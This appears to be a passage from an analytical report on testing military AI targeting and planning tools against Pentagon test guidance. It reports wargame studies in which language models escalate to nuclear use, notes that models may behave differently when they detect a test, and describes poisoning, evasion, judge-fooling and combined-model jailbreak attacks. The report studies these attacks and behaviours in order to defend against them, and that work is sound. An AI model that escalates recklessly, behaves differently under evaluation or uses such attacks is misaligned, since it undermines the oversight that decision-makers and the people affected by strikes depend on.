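Epstein, who runs a wargaming consultancy, tested how consistently such umpires judge. Scripted players proposed 378 actions across nine games, and the umpire set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach for each action to succeed. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so any change in the results came from the umpire. Two language models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judged the same actions twice. Between runs, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed when the models started from a rulebook's number and could adjust it, compared with 14 to 16 percent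 when they set the number themselves.

Averages can hide such changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other, so the number of successes changed by only eight. That is reassuring for estimating an overall pass rate, but it doesn't help a commander assess one plan. One of the exercise's four published conclusions rested on just 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared.

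The exercise concerned a security incident involving AI agents, so the percentages may not carry over to battle plans. Epstein also measured only how much the rulings varied, and a rulebook can give the same ruling every time and still be wrong. Epstein summarises other researchers' findings that AI judges systematically favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own writing. A model that drafts plans is therefore a poor choice for grading them against rival plans.

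### Asking the same question again

Consistency is the only property that testers can measure without a judge. They give a system the same problem several times, or change the wording but not the facts, and see whether the advice changes. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed language models' decisions. Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (2025), a benchmark study, found that recommendations differed widely between models and depended on which state the model was advising.

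Jensen and colleagues extended this work to nuclear policy and newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and asked each model to recommend an action to the state involved. In the escalation scenarios, the choices were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences to the scenarios. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

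A model's five answers all matched on 43 percent of the escalation prompts. This is a strict test: a model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would pass on only about 44 percent of prompts. More worrying, on 24 percent of the prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek's model, the figure was 42 percent. A staff that asked only once could not detect this inconsistency.

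But consistent advice can still be bad. A system that always recommended attacking would get a perfect score for consistency. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five answers matching on 72 percent of prompts, and it recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, so a single score for aggressiveness would describe it badly.

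A change in advice is not always a fault. The models chose nuclear options (almost always threats) in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. The gap could come from prejudice picked up in training or from real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues don't claim to know which. When they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the nuclear share rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT and GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. This rise need not mean that the wording manipulated the models, because a threat to a state's survival is a fact that ought to affect advice.

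A useful test therefore needs to vary both the wording of the request and the facts of the situation. The system should recommend the same plan when the request is reworded, but it should drop the infrared weapon when told that cloud has moved in. A test that only rewords the request will give a high score to a system that ignores the weather.

The answer options also affect the results. In the main test by Jensen and colleagues, the arms-control options were only cooperation or refusal, and GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time. When "None of the above" was added to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on conditions. Some of the refusals in the main test might therefore have been conditional offers if the list had allowed them.

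### From a wargame to real advice

The most alarming results come from games in which the model makes the decisions. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had older models run invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

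Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and at the same time chose an action, which could differ from it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

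As an adviser in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its escalation answers, but as a leader in Payne's games it used them in 64 percent of its games. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts answers and the second counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in 28 percent of games of that length.

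The rest of the gap probably has more to do with the role and the rules. Payne's models had an opponent who also escalated, a memory that kept betrayals fresh, and a contest to win. The briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and one scenario told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A model with these instructions may be playing the character it was given. An adviser's recommendation goes to people who can refuse it, so one reckless answer need not become the starting point for the next turn. (Whether people do refuse such advice is a separate question.)

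The choice of score can change which model looks most dangerous. In Payne's games, simulated accidents occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice and Gemini once, so GPT-5.2 was worse when judged by results. But both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Scoring the choices seems fairer, as long as GPT-5.2 isn't treated as blameless, because good advice allows for the risk of accidents. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

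So I wouldn't read Payne's percentages as estimates of how often a model would advise a real government to use nuclear weapons. They show that a model that exercises restraint in one setting may not in another, which is reason enough to test advice with and without a deadline. Jensen and colleagues give the model a role closer to an adviser's, but their set-up is less like real advising in other ways, since a real staff would ask follow-up questions and give the model documents and tools. They also collected no human answers, so we can't tell whether officers given the same scenarios would have threatened nuclear force more or less often than the models. They recommend testing the configured system that a staff will use.

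## What should testing establish before a system is used?

No single score shows that a system's advice is good, so the authority that decides whether to field it has to combine several kinds of evidence. An assurance case links each claim about the system to its evidence with an explicit argument, so a critic can accept a trial result but reject the argument based on it.

Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based framework of this kind so that the Department of Defense can field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. But the people who write an assurance case usually want the system fielded, and can keep collecting favourable evidence until the case looks strong. Writing down, before each test, the result that would refute the claim partly addresses this weakness.

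For the fictional tool, the main claim might be that a targeting cell can use it in one theatre to nominate vehicles and buildings, which a lawyer and a commander then review. That rests on eight narrower claims:

1. The developers have stated an operating envelope, meaning the tasks, conditions, data and users for which the test evidence holds.
2. Inside the envelope, the tool performs well enough on every important type of object and in every important condition.
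3. Its confidence scores match how often it is right.
4. Outside the envelope, it warns its users or stops nominating.
5. An enemy cannot cheaply deceive it or corrupt its data.
6. Its nominations rest on current records that users can trace.
7. It gives commanders and lawyers the information they need for their legal duties.
8. Typical users can work with it properly when they are short of time.

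### The Pentagon's documents

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on the work that precedes operational testing. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks give practitioners detail on how to do it. The CDAO (2024) also published four frameworks for planning tests, covering AI models, their integration into larger systems, their human users, and operational testing.

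All of these were still current in mid-2026. In June, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for the guidebook. In July, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed the manual with no changes since its release, and the CDAO website still linked to the frameworks.

But the manual does not apply to generative AI, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for reaching a goal. It therefore covers a tool that classifies objects but not a language model that drafts courses of action, although Maven's users were already working with language models. The guidebook describes testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy", and the department intends to update the manual once test procedures for the excluded kinds of AI have matured.

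Some of the gaps date back to at least 2023, when the National Academies committee listed simulation, human-AI teaming and the training of testers among the Air Force's shortcomings. The newer documents cover human use at length, but there was less progress on simulation. According to the guidebook, simulations were not yet ready in 2025 for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

### Performance inside a stated envelope

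An aircraft's envelope is a range of altitudes, speeds and weather. Its behaviour mostly changes smoothly within that range, and engineers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. The guidebook warns that machine-learning models usually have no such theory, and that their failures can be scattered through the envelope instead of at its edges. A tool that finds trucks at noon and at dusk might miss them at four o'clock because of the shadows. Standard test designs sample a limited number of conditions and assume that performance varies smoothly between them, so they tend to make these models look more predictable than they are. The guidebook therefore recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately.

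Testers can check the stated envelope by comparing it with the data. One measure the manual suggests is whether a dataset contains the combinations of features that occur in operations. For example, the fictional tool's data may include snow and camouflage netting, but no netted vehicles in snow. If netted vehicles are common in the theatre in winter, the claim that the evidence covers winter operations is false.

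Averages can also hide a failure on one type of object. Suppose the trial's 100 military objects were 80 trucks and 20 rocket launchers, and the tool found 78 trucks and 12 launchers. It found 90 percent overall but missed eight of the 20 launchers, which may be what the commander fears most. Its 5 percent false-alarm rate could consist of 225 flags on 900 farm vehicles and 270 on the other 9,000 civilian objects. The rate would then be 25 percent for farm vehicles and 3 percent for everything else, so the tool would be about eight times as likely to flag a farm vehicle as any other civilian object. Testers should set a minimum standard for each group in advance. If the tool fails on launchers, the authority could still approve it for trucks and narrow the envelope. (How many launchers a trial needs is a separate problem.)

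Besides the test data that developers and testers share, the manual requires an independent set that developers never see. This is a strong safeguard because a developer who has seen the test cases can tune a model to pass them, even without meaning to. The independent set must also represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data.

### Confidence scores that mean what they say

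A confidence score is calibrated if about 80 percent of the objects scored at 80 percent turn out to be military. If the fictional tool displayed a probability beside each of its 585 flags, testers could check this by grouping the flags by probability and counting the military objects in each group.

| Displayed probability | Flags | Military objects expected | Military objects found | Share found |
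|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25 | 24 | 20 | 80% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 33 | 55% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 21 | 21% |
| 4% | 400 | 16 | 16 | 4% |
| All flags | 585 | 90 | 90 | 15% |

Overall, the scores look excellent, because they imply 90 military objects and there are 90. The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is the average gap between the displayed and actual shares, weighted by the number of flags in each group. Here it is only 1.4 percentage points.

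However, only the top 25 flags, which the tool rated at 96 percent, would lead to strikes. A staff that considers a wrong strike 20 times as bad as a miss would strike only if the probability were above a threshold of just over 95 percent, so it would strike these 25 objects and no others. It would expect one wrong strike but make five. Counting a miss as one unit, the loss would be 100 units, compared with 20 for leaving all 25 objects alone. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since five or more wrong strikes would occur only about three times in a thousand if the 96 percent were accurate.

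A calibration test should concentrate on the scores at which the staff would act. If the gap between those scores and the tool's actual accuracy exceeds a margin set in advance, the tool fails the test. Developers can often correct the scores by changing what the tool displays, in this case from 96 to about 80 percent, and then checking the new scores on fresh data. After that correction, none of the tool's flags would justify a strike without a second source.

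Calibration also depends on how common military objects are. If developers calibrated the tool on a range where half the objects were military, a score of 96 percent would mean odds of 24 to 1. In the fictional area, civilian objects outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of only 24 to 99, or about 20 percent. The tool would recognise vehicles as well as before, but it would still give a score of 96 percent.

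The manual requires accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of military objects found), and leaves programmes to derive other measures to suit the mission. It does not name calibration. The CDAO's framework on human users comes closer to covering it, because it tells testers to compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information a system provides with what its users need. The guidebook discusses calibrated trust at some length, but a user who relies on a score exactly as much as it seems to deserve will still make mistakes if the score is wrong.

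### Behaviour outside the envelope

Every tool will eventually encounter conditions its developers didn't plan for. Testers can give the fictional tool images of vehicle types that were not in its training data, or images from a dirty lens, and record whether it lowers its scores, warns the user or makes no nomination. If it makes high-confidence nominations on a large share of these inputs, the claim of safe behaviour fails.

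The guidebook describes one design for this, called runtime assurance. A monitor checks whether the current input resembles the training data and whether a tiny change to that input would alter the output. If the model seems unreliable, the monitor switches to a simpler and more reliable alternative, which may be a person. Testers have to establish that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works, and that the alternative can perform the task.

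The last of these may be the hardest for a targeting cell. If the monitor sends a tenth of the 10,000 objects to an analyst, and each takes a minute to review, the analyst has nearly 17 hours of work. Someone will be tempted to raise the monitor's tolerance until the backlog disappears, so the test should include the analyst's review workload.

### Deception and corrupted data

Ordinary tests sample conditions that nature and routine operations produce. An enemy will look for conditions in which the tool fails, and adversarial testing imitates that search. A red team might begin with a simulated launcher that the tool finds. The team adds netting, changes the angle or moves the launcher beside a barn, keeps whichever change lowers the tool's score most, and repeats until the tool misses the launcher. The guidebook recommends searches in which each result determines the next test, but notes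 that the available testing tools assume an accredited simulation, so testers should also try the same netting on a real vehicle. If cheap netting cut the number of military objects found from 90 to 40, the claim that the tool is resistant would fail.

A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw, because a better team might have found one. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of trials, can sometimes put a limit on a model's worst error, but they can't rule out poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training data. To test for poisoning, testers can plant corrupted examples in a copy of the data and see whether the developers' checks catch them.

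The manual covers attacks on AI under live fire testing, which examines whether a system can survive attack, and its requirements here are among its firmer ones. The tests must include poisoning and evasion (manipulating inputs to deceive a model), as well as interrogation and extraction, in which an attacker questions a system to obtain information from it.

These attacks mostly target a model's perception or extract information from it. An enemy could also manipulate a recommendation while every detection stays correct. If the enemy learns that a tool ranks radars first, it can switch on old radars it no longer needs so that the staff use munitions on them. A test for this would measure how far the important targets fall down the list, because a detection score would not show this.

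### Current records and legal duties

Both the manual and the guidebook call for data cards, which describe a dataset. The guidebook's version records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how developers altered them, and their limitations. These cards mainly help people trace a model's training. The Iranian school case was a different problem, because the error was in an old intelligence record that targeting staff relied on.

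The manual also requires testers to support the timely detection of data drift, a change in the data that a system receives. A drift monitor typically compares recent inputs as a whole with the training data. In the fictional area, it would probably miss the 50 former barracks that are now housing, because they are only half a percent of the objects and look like any other barracks in the database. A better test is to plant outdated records, check whether the tool shows their age, and have auditors trace a random sample of nominations back to their sources. The claim fails if the tool nominates a building based on a planted record without a warning, or if two apparently independent confirmations come from one old entry.

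Legal duties are harder to turn into tests. The manual requires programmes to show that a system meets the department's five ethical principles for AI by being responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The guidebook says that measurable standards for such principles are not well established. Its table of checks on data includes "lawfulness", but the term there refers to classification, ownership and privacy, not to whether an attack is lawful.

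A more direct test would give military lawyers a set of mock nominations, some with a planted problem, such as a clinic on the ground floor or a harm estimate made before families moved in. One group would judge each case from the tool's screen, and another would judge it from the full file. If the first group approved attacks that the second rejected, the tool would be leaving out information the law requires them to consider. Passing this test wouldn't make any particular attack lawful or replace legal review.

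### Users who are short of time

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has concentrated on the performance and reliability of equipment and neglected how operators work with it. At least on paper, the Pentagon's manual goes further, requiring operational testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

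The CDAO's framework on human users, as the guidebook summarises it, covers 13 topics and is more specific. Testers should measure workload in normal and abnormal conditions, and check whether users still understand the information during realistic spikes in work and whether they know the system's limits. They should assess training on representative personnel, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, because a system that its designers can use may be too difficult for a reservist on a night shift.

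For the fictional tool, testers could plant 20 wrong nominations among several hundred and give typical users five minutes for each nomination in one run and 14 seconds in another. Fourteen seconds is roughly the pace implied by Palantir's account of planning 1,000 strikes in four hours. If users caught 18 of the 20 at the slower pace and six at the faster one, the tool would fail at the pace people would use it, even though its outputs were equally good in both runs.

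Tests of people and AI working together lack settled measures. The guidebook describes metrics for human-machine teams as still evolving, and the CDAO found no ready-made way to measure the effect of a system's explanations. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard* describes a planned standard for such tests, which a working group has been outlining. In the meantime, testers can count missed errors.

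### The missing claim about advice

The tool could satisfy all eight claims and still give poor advice, such as recommending a strike on a correctly identified radar when jamming would have been enough.

Testing that follows the Pentagon's documents would not necessarily expose this fault. The manual includes "recommendations" in its definition of AI, but accuracy, precision and recall require a right answer for each test case, and advice often has none. The manual's broader requirement to judge operational effectiveness allows for testing advice, but the manual does not explain how to do it.

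The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers are rewarded only for detecting attacks. They will tend to produce a detector with so many false alarms that nobody can use it, so testers should check that the penalties in training match commanders' priorities. The same problem arises at a later stage, in deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong strike. The guidebook also warns that good outcomes in a few tests are not enough, and that testers need to know whether decisions were "made for valid reasons".

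The assurance case therefore needs a ninth claim, that a staff makes better decisions with the tool than without it. Testers could randomly assign exercise problems to be worked with or without the tool, as in the Dane County bail trial. They could also have planners who haven't seen the tool's proposals list their own options. The claim would fail if decisions became faster but wrong strikes rose by more than the commander would accept for the extra targets found.

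The guidebook gives a reason to be wary of comparative standards. A requirement that a system detect targets "as well as humans" doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best person or the average one, or with typical or worst performance. Comparing a staff's performance with and without the tool removes some of this ambiguity, because the baseline is the people who will use it. But a weak staff may gain a lot from a tool that would only slow down a strong one, so the operating envelope has to specify which kind of staff took part in the test.

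## How far can test results be relied on once the system is in service?

The evidence in an assurance case comes from a limited number of trials, usually run on one version of a system before it enters service. How far the results can be relied on a year later depends on how many trials there were and how much the system and its surroundings have changed.

### What a clean record supports

Even if the fictional tool gets through 300 trials without a failure, it may still fail sometimes. A tool that fails on average once in every 200 uses has a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 trials.

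If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value left is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, for which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives an exact formula:

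1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Testers need about 300 clean trials to support the claim that the tool fails less than 1 percent of the time, and about 3,000 to support "less than 0.1 percent". Drug-safety specialists call the 3/n shortcut the "rule of three", and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. For example, the trial of the fictional tool included only 20 rocket launchers. Even if the tool had found all 20, it could miss up to 14 percent of launchers in service. To support a miss rate below 5 percent, testers would need 59 launchers with no misses, or 93 with one. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same 14 percent limit for an AI evaluator after 20 clean trials, and judges safety by that upper limit rather than by the absence of failures in testing.

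A low failure rate can still mean frequent failures if people use the tool often enough. If it fails 0.1 percent of the time, a staff that uses it to plan 1,000 strikes a day should expect an average of one failure a day.

Some failure rates are too low to establish by testing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Aviation engineers therefore also model how each part can fail, which nobody can yet do in comparable detail for a large language model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that for failures rarer than about 14 in a million, even 100,000 trials without a failure would less than double the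 odds in favour of a system that fails half as often. But Kaur also argues against dismissing such records, because a system with a 1 percent failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so a record with no failures is strong evidence that the true rate is lower.

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and test the same system that goes into service. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each run ten times. If the tool always gives the same result on the same scenario, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

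Simulations often differ from real use in important ways. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes DARPA's tests of an autonomous dogfighting program. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When it flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots switched it off because of the same novel behaviour that had excited people in the simulator. A planning tool tuned in a simulator could have the same problem.

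The system in service may also differ from the one in the trials. Three hundred trials of Maven with Claude without a failure would be weak evidence of how Maven performs after its move to other models.

According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when medical reviewers see a record with no reported harm, they also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If assessors notice only half of the tool's failures, 300 trials with no recorded failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2 percent. Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and more trials of the same kind would not correct for that.

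### Errors over many steps

So far, each trial has been a single nomination. Before it recommends anything, an AI agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching a database, reading a report and requesting a fuel estimate from another agent. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, all 20 succeed only about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20).

For the whole task to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time, and testers would need roughly 6,000 trials of a step without a failure to show it. Testing the whole task from start to finish takes only about 300 runs without a failure and doesn't assume that errors within a run are independent. But testers then have to judge a recommendation, not just outputs such as search results.

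The 82 percent figure is too low if the agent corrects some of its own mistakes. If it corrected half of them, each step would in effect succeed 99.5 percent of the time, and the whole task about 90 percent of the time.

Assuming a constant chance of success per step is too optimistic if errors become more likely as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks of two to 32 steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve based on a constant chance of success per step fitted the results better than two alternatives. Within long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links, one model succeeded every time with two or four links, 87 percent of the time with eight, and 13 percent with 16. If the chance of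 success per step had been constant, the eight-link result would imply about 76 percent with 16 links.

These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are evidence about the shape of the decline but can't show how many steps a current agent can manage. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and it attributes this to positive correlation between errors. Correlation alone doesn't seem to be enough, because if the same number of errors bunch together in a few bad runs, more of the other runs will contain no errors. For long tasks to do worse than independent errors would imply, the chance of a first error has to rise as the task goes on. Testers can't measure that rise with short tasks, so they should run tasks as long as those that staffs will set.

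Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how useful their test results are. Suppose one always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, while the other fails one time in ten on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each one. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.64. A fielding authority could rule out using the first agent for the tasks it always fails, but it can't do the same for the second, which may fail on any task. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

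### Agent Network and the assumptions behind testing

The Pentagon's Agent Network will depend on long chains of this kind. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, released in June 2026, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are suppliers. The CDAO says the project ranges "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps that leads to a strike.

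The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but gives no criteria for any of them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence official from outside the programme described enthusiasm for letting people across the department build their own agents, but conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

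Richard and colleagues ask how much confidence existing test methods can justify in systems like this. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen experts. For each method, they worked out what must be true of a system for the method to work. This gave them eight assumptions in four groups, and AI agents weaken all eight.

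Richard and colleagues group three assumptions under "specifiability", namely that testers can describe in advance the range of a system's behaviour, its inputs, and the other systems it connects to. Since nobody can test every case, testers sort cases into classes and try examples from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other moves the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both count as "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples one case from that class might try only the harmless one. Agents also choose which sources to consult, and staff can connect new tools after certification.

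Stability also covers three assumptions: that repeated trials are independent draws from the same process, that the evidence remains valid until someone declares a change, and that the system's objective stays fixed. An agent can break the first because its early choices affect its later steps, and the second because its memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same. It can break the third by reordering its priorities, and an observer may not be able to tell whether it did so because of new intelligence or because it misread the commander's intent.

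Composability is the assumption that testers can predict an assembled system's behaviour from tests of its parts. Ordinary software components exchange data in a format that engineers fix in advance, but agents often exchange text that one writes and another interprets, so testers have no fixed specification to test against. The last assumption, supervisability, is that an operator has the authority, the time and a good enough understanding of the system to prevent unacceptable behaviour.

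In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It decides where the map has gaps and which sensors to query to fill them. If a tester changes the weather, the agent may also query different sensors, so the tester can't easily tell which change affected the result. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent passes on its earlier inferences mixed with observations. Its stored inferences now influence the map, but nobody has changed the software, so current practice wouldn't call for a retest.

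In another scenario, an agent drafts courses of action over a long planning cycle and delegates supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each may return a sound plan that assumes different force positions and timings from the others, so all three could pass their own tests and still produce plans that don't work together. Staff officers used to find such conflicts when they coordinated with one another, but here the agent does the coordinating. Two staffs that give the agent the same problem may also receive different plans.

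Variation between plans mainly makes tests harder to interpret, because one good plan is weak evidence that the next will be good. It doesn't prove incompetence, since two human staffs would probably produce different plans too. The paper's wider argument is also an inference, because Richard and colleagues didn't test any agents. They used public documents, and classified programmes may have better methods.

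### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that an agentic system is fit for command and control. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature.

| Claim | Method offered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is suitable for a stated role and context | Sample scenarios from declared conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do | Battlefields are harder to describe in advance than roads |
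| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when its final answer looks acceptable | Check each step and tool call | Human review is slow, and AI judges are unreliable |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules | Block any tool call that breaks a rule | Written rules can't capture a whole mission goal |
| Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeat identical tasks to measure normal variation, then watch for departures | Steady averages can hide changes on particular tasks |
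| Testers can find the source of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replay recorded runs and alter stored items | Few systems record where each stored item came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depended on the wrong information | Trace and repair summaries, copies and later actions | Damage can occur before the correction spreads |
| Evidence about the parts also holds for the assembled system | Test and attack the whole assembly, varying how its agents connect | The number of combinations grows quickly |
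| Testers can observe the exchanges between agents | Distort messages and measure the effects; use structured handovers | The methods are largely untried in command and control |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how errors spread | Insert known faults where one agent hands work to another | Checks at handovers can miss well-formed but false content |
| Testers can detect new behaviour that emerges from the group | Monitor tool use and coordination for drift | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

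The claim about explicit rules is probably the easiest to support, because a checker can block an action without anyone understanding why the agent proposed it. For Agent Network, a rule could hold back any nomination whose location hasn't gone through a no-strike check. That rule wouldn't stop a lawful but foolish nomination, so testers would still have to examine the plan.

AI judges could reduce the work of that examination, but they are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. They consider such judges better suited to sorting runs for further review than to certification.

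The case for testing whole assemblies is stronger. In another cited experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment tested a deliberate attack and did not involve a military planning system, but it shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

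None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Assessing it would require experiments with human operators, which lay outside the review. It would also require a stable baseline, because nobody can tell whether an operator's trust is calibrated if the system's performance keeps shifting. Richard and colleagues leave the fielding authority to decide how much variation is acceptable. The omission of supervisability matters for Agent Network because the Department of War's main reassurance is that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

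### Changes that should trigger a retest

A new model should get the fullest retest, even if it performs better on average, because it may be worse at finding launchers or its 96 percent scores may be less accurate. Testers should also repeat the trials with users, who may accept advice more readily from a model that writes more persuasively. The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for this. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge a recommendation, judging 3,000 would take 500 hours, or about three weeks for four people. That is feasible only if the experts and the test cases are ready before the model arrives.

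A change in data sources can matter just as much. A second source with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent checked the fictional tool's nominations, and 94 percent of the objects it confirmed were military. If the staff replaced that source with one that had a 3 percent false-alarm rate, the share would fall to about 85 percent, even though the tool had not changed. The tool and its sources should therefore be retested together whenever a source is added or lost or a data format changes.

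Sometimes the staff only need to redo the arithmetic. Suppose successful strikes and enemy withdrawals cut the number of military objects in the area from 100 to 20, while the total stays at about 10,000. The tool and the original second source would make errors at the same rates as in the trial, but only about 76 percent of confirmed objects would be military, so the staff would need a new threshold or a third source.

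Accumulated memory is harder to manage because it changes gradually and nobody declares the change. Staff could stop the agent from storing anything, but then it couldn't carry the naval map from one watch to the next. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and periodically giving it a sample of the live system's inputs. If the two give different advice on 40 of 200 inputs, while two runs of the frozen copy differ on only ten, the live system has probably changed, and testers should find out why. They shouldn't automatically restore the old version, since the live system may have learned something true.

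An enemy can make test results out of date without touching the system. If the enemy discovers a kind of netting that hides launchers from the tool, it will use that netting everywhere, and a miss rate of 1 percent could rise to nearly 100 percent within days. The 3/n bound would not hold in this case, because it applies only when future cases resemble the trials.

Repeated attempts also limit how far a clean test record can be relied on. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts such a record covers when a task has several stages. The paper is about AI agents that attempt dangerous tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to an intruder who has to pass four stages to corrupt a targeting database. Suppose testers try each stage ten times and fail every time. Counting each try at a stage as one attempt, this record supports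 a chance of success below 1 percent for at least 169 attempts if a failure sends the intruder back to the beginning, but for only ten if the intruder keeps the progress made so far.

Both figures assume that the intruder's chance of passing a stage never exceeds the chance in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test can't check this assumption, and an enemy who learns from each failure would violate it. Signs of this learning, such as new decoys, a captured copy of the software or a sudden drop in nominations, should prompt new adversarial tests.

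Test evidence also needs an expiry date because some changes will go unnoticed. Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which the evidence expires, and a named owner for any uncertainty the tests leave.

### Is regression testing enough?

One view is that AI needs only more of the practices already used to manage changing software. Programmers rerun old tests after each change to check that everything still works, which is called regression testing. Military software has also depended for decades on databases that go out of date.

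This is largely right for declared changes. A programme that keeps a good set of test cases can rerun them whenever it replaces a model. Richard and colleagues also point to change control plans, through which medical regulators approve a limited range of modifications in advance. A similar plan could let a staff adjust a display or add a map layer without repeating every trial.

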